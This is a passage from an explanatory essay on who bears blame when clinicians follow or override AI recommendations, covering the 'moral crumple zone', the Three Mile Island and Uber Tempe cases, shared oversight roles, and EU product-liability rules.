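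Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 2% chance of cancer, and that a delayed diagnosis is 20 times as harmful as a needless biopsy. Skipping the biopsy has an expected harm of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and doing it has an expected harm of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the patient is better off without it. But if the doctor would bear the full blame for a missed cancer and only a tenth of the blame for a needless biopsy that an AI had recommended, her expected blame is 0.4 if she overrides the AI and 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 if she does the biopsy. With these invented figures, her interests conflict with the patient's whenever the chance of cancer is between about 0.5% and 4.8%.

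In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, about 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had followed or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Participants thought doctors who accepted advice to give standard care were more reasonable than those who rejected it, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not make doctors seem more reasonable than accepting it. Liability is only one influence on doctors, however, and the Kenyan clinical officers often rejected sound advice.

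Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable could make overseers more attentive, but that people who must file a report after each override may accept doubtful output instead. A hospital could reduce that effect by asking clinicians for a short reason when they accept a high-risk recommendation, as well as when they override one.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

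One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room went off because the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators took this to mean the valve was closed, much as the anaesthetist's team took "off" to mean no nitroprusside was flowing. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the misleading light.

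Responsibility was divided similarly after a more recent accident. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent automation complacency among its operators. Prosecutors charged the operator, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of watching a car drive itself, which people do badly.

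A doctor who signs 300 approvals a day is in much the same position as the Uber operator. Her signature makes it look as though someone checked each order and identifies her as the person to blame.

### Who should answer for the error?

The case for holding the clinician responsible is stronger than the crumple-zone argument implies. She has met the patient, can reject the AI's advice and could lose her licence. If the law moved all liability to developers, she would have less reason to check the advice, and developers might withdraw useful tools or add too many warnings to them. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing boards, advised that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

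Negligence law also requires only what a reasonable clinician would have done in the circumstances, not perfection, so in principle a doctor who could not have detected the mistake is not negligent. In practice, she may find it hard to prove that she could not have detected it. *Artificial intelligence tools in clinical neuroradiology* warns that a black-box system's output can be difficult or impossible to assess, or to justify if a patient sues. The mock jurors' verdicts also depended on a procedural detail that did not affect the outcome.

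Radiologists disagree about who should take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take it, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported in 2020 that courts in the UK and Ireland had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

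One way to share responsibility is to assign it to whoever can prevent each kind of error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Under this division, a radiologist would be responsible for missing a bleed that was plainly visible on the scan. The developer and the hospital would be responsible for a decline in the AI's performance that only pooled data could reveal. The hospital would also be responsible for giving the radiologist only 20 seconds per image. American courts already let patients sue hospitals for the hospitals' own negligence, for example in supervising staff or maintaining equipment, so holding hospitals responsible in this way would not require an entirely new kind of liability.

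The European Union is moving some of the responsibility to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving the manufacturer was negligent. A court can presume a defect under certain conditions if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

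However, a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. A developer could argue that its ECG software performs as documented, and that the manual tells doctors to confirm every diagnosis. That defence should be weaker if doctors cannot realistically check them all. Article 14 requires oversight to address "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, and after decades of research on automation, a developer would struggle to argue that over-reliance was unforeseeable.
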